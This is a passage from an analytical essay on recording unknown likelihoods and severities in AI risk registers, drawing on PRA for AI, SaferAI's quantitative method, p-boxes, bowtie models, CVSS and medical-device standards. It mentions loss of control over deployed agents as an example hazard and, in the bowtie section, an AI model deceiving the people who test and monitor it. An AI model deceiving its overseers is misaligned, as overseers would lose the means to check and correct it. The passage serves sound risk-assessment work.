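| 2 (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 (below 1 in 1 trillion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assessors don't have to multiply level numbers, which avoids the arithmetic that Krisper objected to. But the likelihood scale has a gap. In the July 2025 version of the paper, level 1 stops at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in 1 trillion, so a probability of 1 in 10 billion has no level. This makes little difference for small harms, because the risk level is 0 or 1 on both sides of the gap. For a harm of severity 6, however, the risk level is 6 at likelihood level 1 and 0 at likelihood level 0. The paper's examples for level 0 are impossibilities, which suggests that assessors should round probabilities in the gap up to level 1.

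The table can also rank a smaller expected harm above a larger one. Severity 5 with likelihood level 5 has a risk level of 6, while severity 3 with likelihood level 8 has a risk level of 7. But at the lower limits of the bands, the expected number of deaths is 3.5 million × 1/10,000 = 350 for the first combination and 700 × 1/10 = 70 for the second. The first is also higher at the upper limits (500,000 deaths compared with 40,000) and at the geometric middle of the bands (about 13,000 compared with 1,700).

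A designer may have good reason to set risk levels that don't strictly follow expected deaths, such as giving more attention to harms that will probably occur soon. However, the paper says users can derive expected losses from an assessment, and a reader who uses risk levels to compare those losses will sometimes rank hazards in the wrong order. Even within risk level 6, expected deaths at the lower limits range from 5 to 350.

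Experience with the framework is limited. Specialists from several high-risk fields reviewed it and liked its division of scenarios into steps, but the paper defers studies of whether different teams reach the same ratings. The project's website, PRA for AI, dates the current spreadsheet, version 0.9.1-alpha, to November 2024 and lists a detailed assessment of a foundation model among the planned updates.

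H1 falls below the scale because its largest loss is £50,000 and severity 1 starts at $10 million, which is reasonable for a framework about harm to society. For H2, assessors would have to choose one of eight tenfold likelihood bands, not counting level 0, although their evidence rules out none of them. For H3, the framework lets them record several pairs of severity and likelihood for one scenario, so a costly outage and a global catastrophe could have separate entries. But each entry needs a likelihood, so the assessors would have to make several guesses instead of one.

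### Intervals over levels and probabilities

If assessors choose both ends of a range, its width can reflect the evidence. On an ordinal scale, an interval such as 2 to 4 gives the lowest and highest levels that remain possible. It relies only on the order of the levels, unless someone replaces it with its midpoint. Replacing 1 to 5 with 3 assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and it would return H3 to the mid-scale guess that scored 9 in the register of point ratings.

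Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, recommend ranges for impact, one of their two ratings. An assessor inspects a software project's files and logs and scores 62 security controls from 0 to 3. A program then calculates the feasibility, also from 0 to 3, of attack techniques selected from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The project's owner separately rates each technique's impact from negligible (0) to severe (3). Huang and colleagues advise recording a minimum and a maximum where the impact is uncertain or disputed. Summaries for managers should use the maximum, and analysts may repeat the calculation with the minimum to see how much the result changes.

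This is sensible advice, but the researchers did not test it. They applied the framework to five open-source projects and set every impact to 2, because a project's public files do not show where people use the software or what a failure would cost. Assessors also cannot express doubt about feasibility as a range, because each control must score 0, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers consider a missing result unacceptable in an operational assessment, so they used a mathematical solver to prove that every combination of scores leads to a feasibility level.

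The table below extends the same rule to both fields of the example register.

| Entry | Likelihood range | Severity range | Maximums | Minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, customer-data leak | 4 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| H2, help to a weapon maker | 1–5 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| H3, loss of control over deployed agents | 1–5 | 1–5 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 |

The maximums alone give H2 and H3 the same top rating, as Australia's higher-rating rule does. The minimums differ, because H2 would be a catastrophe if it happened at all, while H3 might be trivial. A summary should therefore include both ends of the interval, and the calculation with the minimum should be required when the range is wide.

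Intervals can also record probabilities. An entry of 0.5% to 2% allows every probability in between without indicating which is most plausible. In PRA for AI, this estimate would span likelihood levels 6 and 7, which meet at 1%. Assessors would have to choose one level, whereas an interval records the whole estimate. If the size of the loss is known, the expected loss is also an interval. For a loss of £2 million, it is £10,000 to £40,000.

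The register must also state what the ends of the range mean. They may be firm limits, or they may mark a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, where values outside the interval are possible but hard to reconcile with the data. An expert's interval may be narrower still, covering only the range that the expert thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. A reader who takes the ends of "0.5% to 2%" as firm limits could badly misread an expert's interval of this kind.

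For H2, the evidence supports no interval narrower than 0 to 1. Recording that interval adds no information about the likelihood, but it prevents readers from treating a guess as a finding. If later evidence ruled out only the highest probabilities, assessors could lower the upper end and leave the lower end at 0. A single best guess could not show that only the upper end had changed.

### Probability boxes

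Sometimes assessors know a little about the shape of a distribution but not enough to draw it. A probability box, or p-box, puts bounds on the whole distribution. For an uncertain quantity *X*, such as the loss from an incident, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that *X* is no more than *x*. A p-box consists of a lower function *L* and an upper function *U*, with

*L*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) ≤ *U*(*x*) for every *x*.

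Every distribution that stays between the two functions remains possible. Assessors do not have to choose one or say which is more plausible.

Suppose that the assessors of H3 could defend two statements about the loss from an incident in which staff lose control of an agent. There is at least a 50% chance that the loss is no more than £100,000, and at least a 90% chance that it is no more than £10 million. These figures are invented. The probability of a loss above £10 million is then somewhere between 0 and 10%. The average loss is highest if half the probability sits at £100,000, another 40% at £10 million and the last 10% at the maximum possible loss, *M*:

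highest average loss = 0.5 × £0.1 million + 0.4 × £10 million + 0.1 × *M* = £4.05 million + 0.1 × *M*

If *M* is £1 billion, the average cannot exceed about £104 million. If *M* is £1 trillion, it could be about £100 billion. Without a maximum, the average has no upper limit. The p-box keeps both statements that the assessors could defend and shows that they cannot bound the average because the maximum is missing. An interval from zero with no upper end would have lost both statements.

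A p-box for the likelihood of H2 reduces to an interval for one probability, because an attack either occurs within the year or does not. A p-box can, however, describe the number of deaths if an attack occurs. Assessors know that this number would reach their threshold for mass casualties, so *U* is 0 below that threshold and 1 from there on, while *L* is 0 throughout. For the real H3, assessors have no evidence for either statement in the example, so *F* could take almost any shape. Two curves are also harder to read and sort than two numbers, so a p-box is worth the extra effort only when assessors have partial knowledge that an interval would lose.

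### Distributions from expert estimates

With a full distribution, a register can support statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to produce them. The team, at the organisation SaferAI, developed the method on cyber attacks that use large language models. It also intends the method for biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market. The method has six steps:

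1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. In the cyber example this gives 560 possible combinations, which they cut to a small representative set using past incidents, plausibility and the ways in which AI could help most.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** Yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success. Analysts divide the probability of success into the steps that an attack requires.
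3. **Estimate the baseline.** They estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical rates, case studies and incident reports.
4. **Choose indicators.** They match steps in the model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
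6. **Combine the estimates.** Analysts fit a distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one random value from every distribution, calculates the damage and repeats this many times, which builds up a distribution of yearly damage.

In the fifth step, an expert might have to say how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given task were the hardest that its model could solve more than nine times in ten. The team aims for about five tasks of increasing difficulty per quantity and draws a curve through the answers. A later model's benchmark score can then be used to produce a new risk estimate without a new panel. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and may change them. Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between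 those two values. The range reflects the expert's uncertainty about the quantity, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. The team also uses language models as estimators, since few people are expert in both AI and the relevant kind of harm.

Dividing an attack into many steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a safeguard would help most, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks. A model with ten detailed steps leaves out any route that does not follow those steps, whereas an expert asked whether a state could break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often states succeed, including by methods nobody has listed. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined result may describe no attack that could actually occur. Analysts therefore stop dividing a step when dividing it further would add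 more error than it removes.

Like PRA for AI, the method follows a chain of events, but each estimate is a range with its own width, not one of a set of fixed bands. Murray and colleagues contrast their step-by-step estimates with the three-factor formula in PRA for AI. That formula is a simplified example, and PRA for AI also allows longer chains, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

The paper reports one check on the baseline estimates. A cyber security expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which the team had falsified, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with extensive records, and it shows that he could recognise wrong figures about attacks made without AI. Nobody could run the same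 check on H2's likelihood, because there is no established figure to falsify.

The method also requires benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, because a benchmark that leading models have mastered cannot distinguish between them. Once a new model solves every task, the analysts have to extend the curve beyond the last point the experts judged. This is most likely to happen with the most capable models, whose risks are also the least familiar.

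The width of the resulting range depends heavily on how the simulation treats links between the quantities. An invented scenario has 50 attackers, 4 attempts each per year, a 2% chance of success and £3 million of damage per success, so the best guess for yearly damage is £12 million. Each of the four quantities is also assumed to have a lognormal distribution, with a 90% interval from a third of the stated figure to three times it. If the four errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the 90% interval for damage runs from about £1.3 million to £108 million. If they all go in the same direction, for example because a new model brings in more attackers and also makes each of them more skilful, it runs from about £150,000 to £970 million.

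### What a distribution assumes about H2 and H3

The quantitative method gives some useful information about H2. Murray and colleagues note that data on harm from AI are scarce, but that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound for that kind of weapon. By the earlier 3/*T* calculation for events that have not yet happened, 30 years without an attack would limit the rate to about 0.1 a year, and the chance of an attack next year to about 10%. That bound applies to a period when attackers had little or no help from AI. If a model could make attacks ten times as frequent, the upper bound would rise to one attack a year. A bound on H2 therefore requires a bound on the effect of AI, which H2's evidence does not provide.

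No distribution can express an expert's complete ignorance of H2's likelihood, because every distribution favours some values over others on some scale. A flat distribution from 0 to 1 has an average of 50%. One that is flat on a logarithmic scale, from one in a million to 1, gives every tenfold band the same weight and has an average of about 7%. Both look like expressions of ignorance, but a committee would respond differently to a 50% chance of a mass-casualty attack than to a 7% chance.

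The third step of the method has little evidence to draw on for H3. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so historical rates cannot anchor the estimates as they do for cyber crime. Severity estimates are also fragile, because experts usually give a few points on a distribution and the analyst chooses the rest. Suppose experts put the median loss at £1 million and the chance of a loss above £10 million at 5%. A lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution, which has more frequent extremes, fit these estimates equally well, so the estimates give no basis for choosing between them. Under the lognormal, the average loss is about £2.7 million and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than about £76 million. The Pareto gives the same chance of losing more than £500 million, and its average loss is infinite.

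Triangular distributions are popular because they need only a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *c* and a highest value *b*. The density rises linearly from zero at *a* to a peak at *c*, then falls linearly to zero at *b*. The average is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, and values above *b* have zero probability. This is acceptable when *b* is a real limit, such as the number of customers in a database. If a hazard cannot be bounded, an assessor who enters *b* is claiming a limit that the evidence does not support.

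Choosing extreme ends to be safe does not help, because a high upper end raises the average. If the likelihood of H2 can be anything from 0 to 1, the average is (1 + *c*)/3, which is at least 33% even if the most likely value is 0. To get a lower average, the analyst has to lower *b*. With *b* at 10% and *c* at 2%, the average is 4%, but the entry now rules out a likelihood of 11%. For deaths, if *b* is the world's population, about 8 billion, the average is at least 2.7 billion, whatever number the assessors consider most likely.

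Triangular distributions are also easy to use in a bowtie model, which analysts can build for a hazard like H3. The unwanted event, loss of control, goes in the middle of a diagram. The threats that could cause it go on the left, each with barriers that might stop that threat, and the possible consequences go on the right, with barriers that might limit them. To calculate the probability of loss of control, analysts multiply the probability of each threat by the probability that all its barriers fail, then add the results. The sum is exact only if no two threats can cause loss of control in the same period.

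The output of such a model can look far more certain than its inputs. In an invented example, five threats each have a probability between 0 and 20% (most likely 10%), and each has its own barrier, which fails with a probability between 20% and 80% (most likely 50%). The probability of losing control is 0 if all ten numbers are at their lowest and 80% if they are all at their highest. A simulation that draws the numbers independently from triangular distributions gives an average of 25% and a 90% interval of about 16% to 34%. The interval is narrow because a high draw for one threat tends to offset a low draw for another. If all ten numbers rise and fall together, the interval is about 5% to 59%. Real barriers may well fail together, since an AI model that can deceive the people testing it might also deceive those monitoring it.

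Running the simulation for longer does not address this. With 1,000 independent runs, random sampling moves the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, and more runs would only make a result based on the same assumptions look more precise. A bowtie also counts only the threats drawn on it, so H3's unlisted scenarios contribute zero to the total.

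## An explicit unknown level that covers the whole scale

Assessors who cannot narrow a likelihood or severity can enter a full-range unknown to record that they examined the hazard and that every level of the scale remains possible. This entry removes the need for the guesses in the earlier versions of H2 and H3. But readers may mistake it for a blank cell, and a program that computes scores may replace it with a number.

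### What a blank or an "unknown" can mean

A blank cell or the word "unknown" has at least four possible meanings.

| Status | Meaning | Example | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet assessed | Nobody has examined the evidence | A hazard that someone added to the register yesterday | The entry makes no claim |
| Not applicable | The harm cannot arise from this system | Help to a weapon maker, for a program that only sorts invoices | None |
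| Assessors disagree | Assessors hold narrower views that conflict | One expert rates H2's likelihood 1 and another rates it 4 | Those that some assessor defends |
| Full-range unknown | Assessors examined the evidence and could not exclude any level | H2's likelihood | All |

Two experts who both think every level is possible for H2 agree completely. If instead one expert rates H2 at 1 and another rates it at 4, they disagree, and neither thinks every level is possible. One may know something the other does not, and replacing both ratings with "unknown" in the register hides the disagreement that would give people a reason to find out.

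The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is widely used in computer security, merges some of these meanings. It rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. In version 3.1, several fields accept the value "Not Defined", which means there is too little information to choose another value. Analysts may also omit these fields, and programs must then treat them as "Not Defined". A reader therefore can't tell whether an analyst looked for information and found too little or never looked.

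Sometimes the value is unknown only to the people who keep the record. A software vendor may announce a flaw but refuse to give details, so the maintainers of a public database have to score a flaw that the vendor understands well. Outside auditors may similarly lack information that an AI developer has, so an unknown entry should include who made the assessment and what access they had.

A full-range unknown can be recorded only for a hazard that has a row in the register. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* sorts AI risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. A full-range unknown suits its "known unknowns" well, which are acknowledged gaps such as sudden jumps in a system's capabilities. It can't represent "unknown unknowns", which nobody has thought to list. For those, the paper recommends adaptable strategies and an ample safety margin in the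 assessment.

### A set of levels, not a uniform distribution

On a five-level scale, a full-range unknown is the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. For a probability, it is the interval from 0 to 1, and for a financial loss, it runs from zero with no upper limit. These ranges show which values are possible, but not how likely each one is.

An unknown level does not specify how likely each of the five levels is. A uniform distribution would treat them as equally likely and give the top level a 20% chance. On the UK toolkit's scale, the top level is a probability above 80%, so the entry for H2 would assign a 20% chance to a mass-casualty attack being almost certain within the year. Nothing in H2's evidence supports that 20% figure.

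A uniform distribution over levels also depends on how the scale is divided. Suppose the toolkit's designers split the top level into 80–90% and over 90%. Each of the six levels then gets a probability of one in six, so the probability that the likelihood is above 80% rises from 20% to 33%, although nobody has learned anything about the hazard. The full-range set covers the same probabilities before and after the split.

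Existing scales differ by much more than this. Equal weights on the toolkit's five levels imply a 60% chance that the likelihood is above 20%, while equal weights on levels 1 to 8 in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* imply only a 12.5% chance that it is 10% or higher. These claims contradict each other only because the designers put the boundaries between levels in different places.

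The argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. This works for a die, whose faces are physically alike, but the levels of a risk scale have no such symmetry. An organisation that needs an expected loss must still choose some weights, and equal ones may be as good as any. But it can state them in the calculation and leave the register cell at full range, so that other readers can try different weights.

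A distribution does have one advantage, which is that probability theory provides a rule for revising it. Suppose H2 has the same chance of occurring each year, independently of other years, and three years pass without an attack. An assessor who started with the ordinary flat distribution discussed earlier now has an average likelihood of 20%, and one who started with the logarithmic flat distribution has an average of about 2%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from their starting weights, since both used the same evidence.

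A full-range unknown allows both starting distributions and every other one. No matter how long the record without an attack is, some allowed distribution still gives an average close to 0 and another gives one close to 1, so the usual rule never narrows the interval. This is a serious drawback if the entry is supposed to improve with evidence.

Assessors can also narrow the range by excluding values that would make the observed record too unlikely. The earlier 3/*T* calculation does this at 95% confidence. Three years without an attack exclude only the top level, so H2's entry changes from "1 to 5" to "1 to 4". The register should state the 95% confidence level because it is a convention. The new limit may not hold for a more capable model.

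### One-sided entries

Evidence often supports only a lower limit or only an upper one. On a five-level scale, "at least 3" is the set {3, 4, 5}. For a probability, "at most 1 in 1,000" is the interval from 0 to 0.001. H2's severity suits a one-sided entry because the number of deaths has a lower limit but no upper one. Readers can't see this from a rating of 5, but they could from "at least 1,000 deaths", if 1,000 were the threshold.

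When one step in a chain of events has an unknown probability, a register can still record an upper limit for the whole chain, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024) describes how medical-device manufacturers often divide the probability of harm into two factors, P1 and P2. If P1 is completely unknown but P2 is at most 1 in 1,000, the probability of harm is also at most 1 in 1,000, and an assessor who wrote "unknown" for the whole row would lose that limit. The calculation requires real probabilities, but Gorczyca and colleagues point out that manufacturers often enter numbers from their own scales that are not probabilities in the mathematical sense.

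Software can easily corrupt these entries, for example if a spreadsheet stores "at least 3" as 3, which turns a lower limit into a best guess. A safer design has separate fields for the lowest possible value, the highest possible value and the status. For H2's likelihood, these would contain 1, 5 and "assessed". The status field is necessary because the same pair of numbers could come from two confident assessors, one who chose 1 and one who chose 5.

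### What an unknown likelihood still shows

A known severity can limit the risk level even when the likelihood is unknown, as the risk table in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* shows. Assessors who cannot prove that a harm is impossible can exclude likelihood level 0, which leaves levels 1 to 8. The table below gives the lowest and highest risk level for each severity when any of those eight levels is possible, and when assessors can defend either a lower or an upper limit on the likelihood.

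| Severity | Likelihood unknown | Below 1 in 1,000 | At least 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal | 0–4 | 0–2 | 3–4 |
| 2, tragic | 0–5 | 0–3 | 4–5 |
| 3, severe | 1–7 | 1–4 | 5–7 |
| 4, devastating | 3–8 | 3–5 | 6–8 |
| 5, extreme | 4–9 | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 6–9 | 6–8 | 8–9 |

A hazard of severity 6 has a risk level of at least 6 even when its likelihood is entirely unknown. The risk level cannot exceed 4 for a hazard of severity 1, or 5 for one of severity 2. The assessors can therefore rank the possible global catastrophe above both without guessing its likelihood. The last two columns show how much a rough limit on likelihood would help. Knowing that it is at least 1 in 1,000 would narrow the risk level of a severity 6 hazard from four possible values to two.

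These results depend on excluding likelihood level 0, because including it would lower the minimum to 0 in every row. A probability can be below 1 in a trillion without anyone being able to prove it, but an assessor who relied on such a low figure to dismiss a global catastrophe would need an argument nearly as strong as a proof.

The minimum of 6 also reflects the table designers' judgement that even a 1 in 100 million chance of a global catastrophe deserves that level. It doesn't mean that the expected harm is well understood. Severity 6 starts at 500 million deaths, so at the lower limits of the bands, expected deaths range from 5 at likelihood level 1 to 50 million at level 8, a ten-million-fold difference within a range of four risk levels.

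The severity 6 row makes the unknown level look more useful for H2 than it is. If a mass-casualty attack could kill from 20 to more than 500 million people, its severity could be 2 to 6 and its risk level 0 to 9. With a defensible minimum of 40,000 deaths, its risk level would be 3 to 9. A better lower limit on severity would therefore be useful for H2 even if its likelihood stayed unknown. H3 could have any risk level from 0 to 9, and some of its outcomes, such as an hour of lost work, are too small for the scale.

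### Default rules for missing values

Most programs need one number in every field rather than a set of levels, so their designers choose a default rule that sets the value of a missing or unknown entry. The scores below come from applying three simple rules to the example register, using the toolkit's formula of likelihood × severity.

| Missing value becomes | H1, customer-data leak | H2, help to a weapon maker | H3, loss of control over deployed agents |
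|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Middle level | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Highest level | 8 | 25 | 25 |

The data leak ranks first under the lowest-level rule and last under the other two. The assessors made no new judgement in any row, so the difference in ranking comes from the choice of rule.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from a public database for 13 types of harm, on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Software that uses a large language model assigns the levels from the incident reports. The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

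This is a fair reading of many entries, since a pricing error in an online shop, for example, is unlikely to have injured anyone. It is less reliable for psychological harm, which a news report may omit even when it occurred. The "Negligible" count therefore combines small harms, absent harms and unreported harms. MIT warns that the reports vary in depth and reliability, and says its software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This agreement is evidence that the software reads the reports well, but neither software nor experts can recover what the reports omit. An assessor using the tracker to estimate the severity of H3 should not count every "Negligible" as evidence of a harmless incident.

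CVSS version 3.1 lets an organisation rate how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system matter to it as "Low", "Medium" or "High", and treats "Not Defined" as "Medium". Suppose a flaw lets a remote attacker read all of a system's data, without special access or a user's help, but does no other damage. It scores 5.7 ("medium") if the organisation rates the importance of confidentiality as "Low", 7.5 ("high") if "Medium" and 9.3 ("critical") if "High". An organisation that leaves the field blank gets 7.5, with no sign that the score could be almost two points higher or lower.

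Another field, report confidence, records how sure analysts are that a flaw exists and that they have its details right. "Not Defined" has the same effect as "Confirmed" and leaves the score unchanged. "Unknown" means that there are signs of a flaw but its cause is unclear or the reports conflict, and it multiplies the score by 0.92. A flaw with a score of 9.0 ("critical") keeps that score if the analyst skips the field, but drops to 8.3 ("high") if the analyst investigates and finds the reports unreliable.

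This makes some sense, because a flaw that may not exist is less urgent than a confirmed one. But "Unknown" is the lowest level of this field and does not mean that every level remains possible. A risk register that copied both the word and its multiplier would lower a hazard's score because the assessors admitted they did not understand the hazard.

Version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which the non-profit organisation FIRST maintains, uses the worst case more consistently. "Not Defined" now counts as "High" for the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For how far attackers have got with exploiting a flaw, it counts as "Attacked", the highest value.

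Version 4.0 also distinguishes between finding no evidence of attacks and not having looked. Analysts enter "Not Defined" if they have no reliable intelligence about attacks. They enter "Unreported", the lowest value, if they have reliable intelligence and have found no attacks, no public code that demonstrates one and no tools that would make one easier. Analysts can therefore lower the score by looking for evidence and finding none. The equivalent for H2 would be to accept "no known attempts" as evidence of a low likelihood only from a team with a working way to detect attempts.

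FIRST sets no default for one optional field, in which vendors may state whether a flaw could injure people. The specification warns that a missing value does not mean there is no danger to safety. This avoids MIT's problem of treating a missing value as safe. But the field never affects the score, so a reader who sorts by score won't notice whether a vendor reported a danger or left the field blank.

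In version 3.1, the fields that describe a flaw itself are mandatory and have no "Not Defined" option, so a database needs a rule for when a vendor withholds information. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, its analysts assume the worst case, and a flaw with no details at all scores 10.0, the maximum. This works well when someone else has the missing information, because a vendor who thinks the score is too high can publish the details. It works less well for H2, because nobody has the missing information. Like Australia's higher-rating rule, it also has the drawback that a poorly understood flaw looks the same as a confirmed severe one.

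The National Vulnerability Database has also used an algorithm to estimate several missing values for about 13,000 flaws published before November 2005, and it describes the resulting scores as approximations. This kind of estimation is reasonable when there are thousands of similar flaws to compare, but there is no such group for H3.

Medical-device manufacturers have a recognised category for risks whose probability is unknown. The companion guidance to ISO 14971 (ISO, 2020) has a separate clause titled "Risks for which probability cannot be estimated". ISO 14971 itself, which SIST's *Medical devices* (2020) reproduces as a Slovenian standard, treats the probability of harm and its severity as separate components of risk, so manufacturers can still assess how severe the harm would be.

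The related standard IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. According to Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device manufacturers, the 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of failure if a software failure could lead to a hazard, but since a 2015 amendment this assumption applies only when they choose the software's safety class. The safety class determines how rigorous the software's development must be.

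The amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), describes the new classification as including a risk-based approach. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* shows that manufacturers start from class C, the highest, "by default". They then ask whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation, and whether the risk is still unacceptable after considering safeguards outside the software. Manufacturers can therefore justify a lower class with evidence about consequences and safeguards, but not on the grounds that the probability of failure is unknown.

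Johner Institute objects to using the 100% assumption more widely. Under that assumption, a program that displays a patient's medication would always show the wrong one, and harm would be avoided only if staff noticed the error or the patient tolerated it. The risk would rarely be acceptable, however well the manufacturer had built the program. The institute adds that a single test with the correct output disproves a literal 100%. It quotes Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, as saying that the assumption was only for classification.

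The same default can therefore be sensible in one calculation and harmful in another. Assuming certain failure when choosing a development process gives a manufacturer extra work, but assuming it when deciding whether to sell the product would rule out most standalone software. A register can keep "unknown" in the cell and let each calculation apply its own default. The result should be shown with the default used, for example "25, with unknown likelihood set to 5". Australia's higher-rating rule could work this way, as long as the original unknown stayed visible.

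### Preventing "unknown" from becoming an easy answer

The AI schemes that use ratings give assessors little scope to record an unknown that covers the whole scale. The UK toolkit requires a score from 1 to 5, and Huang and colleagues treat a missing result as unacceptable. PRA for AI states that full causal pathways "often remain uncertain or unknowable", but its assessment steps include no unknown level for likelihood or severity.

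One reason not to offer an unknown level is that assessors could use it for every hazard, since it takes less work than an estimate and nobody can later prove it wrong. If every row ran from 1 to 5, the register would look honest but be useless for setting priorities.

Assessors may also give up too early because a probability is hard to estimate. Johner Institute makes this point about software failures. Manufacturers can consult published defect rates, test the program, examine similar earlier products and collect user reports. Levels on a medical-device risk matrix usually span a factor of about 100, so even a rough estimate may be enough to choose one.

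This is a good argument for looking for evidence, but the evidence has to concern the quantity recorded in the register. The institute suggests that carefully developed and thoroughly tested new software should fail in at most 1% of uses, though it cites no study for that figure. A failure rate per use, like a red-teamer's success rate per attempt, puts almost no limit on the yearly likelihood unless the manufacturer also knows how often people will use the software.

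Conditions for using the unknown level can address both problems. Assessors would have to explain why each end of the scale remains possible, list the evidence they sought, describe what would narrow the range and give the rating an expiry date. The example entry below, for H2's likelihood, uses invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Assessed; levels 1 to 5 remain possible |
| Why the lowest level remains possible | No confirmed attack; makers may lack materials that a model cannot supply |
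| Why the highest level remains possible | The model helps with some steps in tests; nobody knows how many people would try |
| Evidence sought | Capability tests, incident reports, interviews with two outside specialists |
| What would lower the upper limit | Strong evidence that the model cannot help with a step that every known route requires |
| What would raise the lower limit | Reliable reports of several serious attempts |
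| Assessors and access | Internal safety team with full access to the model |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if a new model enters service |

The main restriction on entering an unknown level is that assessors must explain why both the lowest and highest levels remain possible. H1's assessors could not do this, because several past leaks from similar tools count against the lowest likelihood level and the known costs count against the highest severity level. They would have to enter a range or a point instead. If H2's assessors could explain only why the highest level remains possible, they should enter a one-sided limit.

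The two fields on what would narrow the range also show whether the unknown is temporary. An organisation can commission a capability test next month, but it must wait for ten years of attack data to accumulate. If the assessors cannot name any evidence that would change the entry, they may have described the harm too vaguely, as they probably did for H3. Splitting H3 into rows for specific harms could remove some of the unknowns without new data.

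An expiry date keeps readers from mistaking an old "unknown" entry for a current one. After that date, the status should change to "not yet assessed", and the register should not insert a number automatically. A fixed date alone is too slow when the evidence changes quickly. FIRST recommends that organisations update their information about attacks as often as possible and automate its use in scoring. For H2, a new model or a confirmed attempt should make the entry expire early. The organisation decides separately what to do about the hazard in the meantime.

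A program can enforce some of these conditions. Gorczyca and colleagues built a system that checks whether medical-device risk files are complete, for instance whether every identified risk has a mitigation, but not whether the mitigation is adequate. A similar check could reject an unknown rating that lacks an expiry date or an explanation, but a person would still have to judge whether the assessors made a serious search or copied the same text into every row.

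If the conditions applied only to unknowns, they could also encourage guessing, because an assessor could enter a 2 without explanation but would have to complete eight fields to enter an unknown. Assessors should therefore have to provide evidence in proportion to how much of the scale each entry excludes. A likelihood of 2 for H2 excludes four of the five levels, so the assessor should have to explain why the probability is at least 5% and no more than 20%.

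## Combining and ranking entries when some are unknown

Managers still need totals and a ranked list from a register that contains ranges and unknowns. Software can calculate both from the lowest and highest possible values, without replacing an unknown with a guess. How useful the result is depends on the calculation. A step of unknown likelihood in a chain of events may raise the upper limit only slightly, but an unknown loss in a sum can leave the total with no upper limit.

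### A chain with one unknown step

Suppose assessors divide an attack like the one in H2 into three steps: someone tries to build a weapon with the model's help, they complete it, and it causes mass casualties. The assessors put the probability of the first step at 0.1 to 0.3 within a year and that of the last at 0.01 to 0.02, but they cannot bound the middle one. These figures are invented, and they assume more evidence than the register has for H2.

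If each later figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of a step once the earlier steps have happened, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the three. Multiplying the lower ends and then the upper ends gives its range:

lowest = 0.1 × 0 × 0.01 = 0

highest = 0.3 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.006

No probability exceeds 1, so the unknown step cannot raise the total above 0.6%, the product of the known steps' upper limits. This cap is lower than the 2% that assessors would get from the smallest factor alone. The unknown step could have a probability of 0, so the lower limit on the total falls to 0. If evidence later showed that at least half of those who tried would finish the weapon, the lower limit would rise to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

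On the UK toolkit's scale, the range from 0 to 0.006 falls entirely within level 1, which covers likelihoods below 5%. Assessors could therefore enter a likelihood level without knowing anything about the middle step. If they assumed 0.5 for that step and used the midpoints of the others, they would get 0.0015. Readers could not tell from that figure alone that the true value could be four times as high.

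The cap is valid only if every step is necessary. An analyst can make any chain look safe by adding steps, since ten steps with upper ends of 0.5 give a cap of about 0.001. Murray and colleagues, who also multiply conditional probabilities, leave out steps that would help an attacker but are not required for the attack. They also avoid steps that repeat a cause of failure from earlier in the chain, because including them would count that cause twice.

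### When nobody knows how the steps are linked

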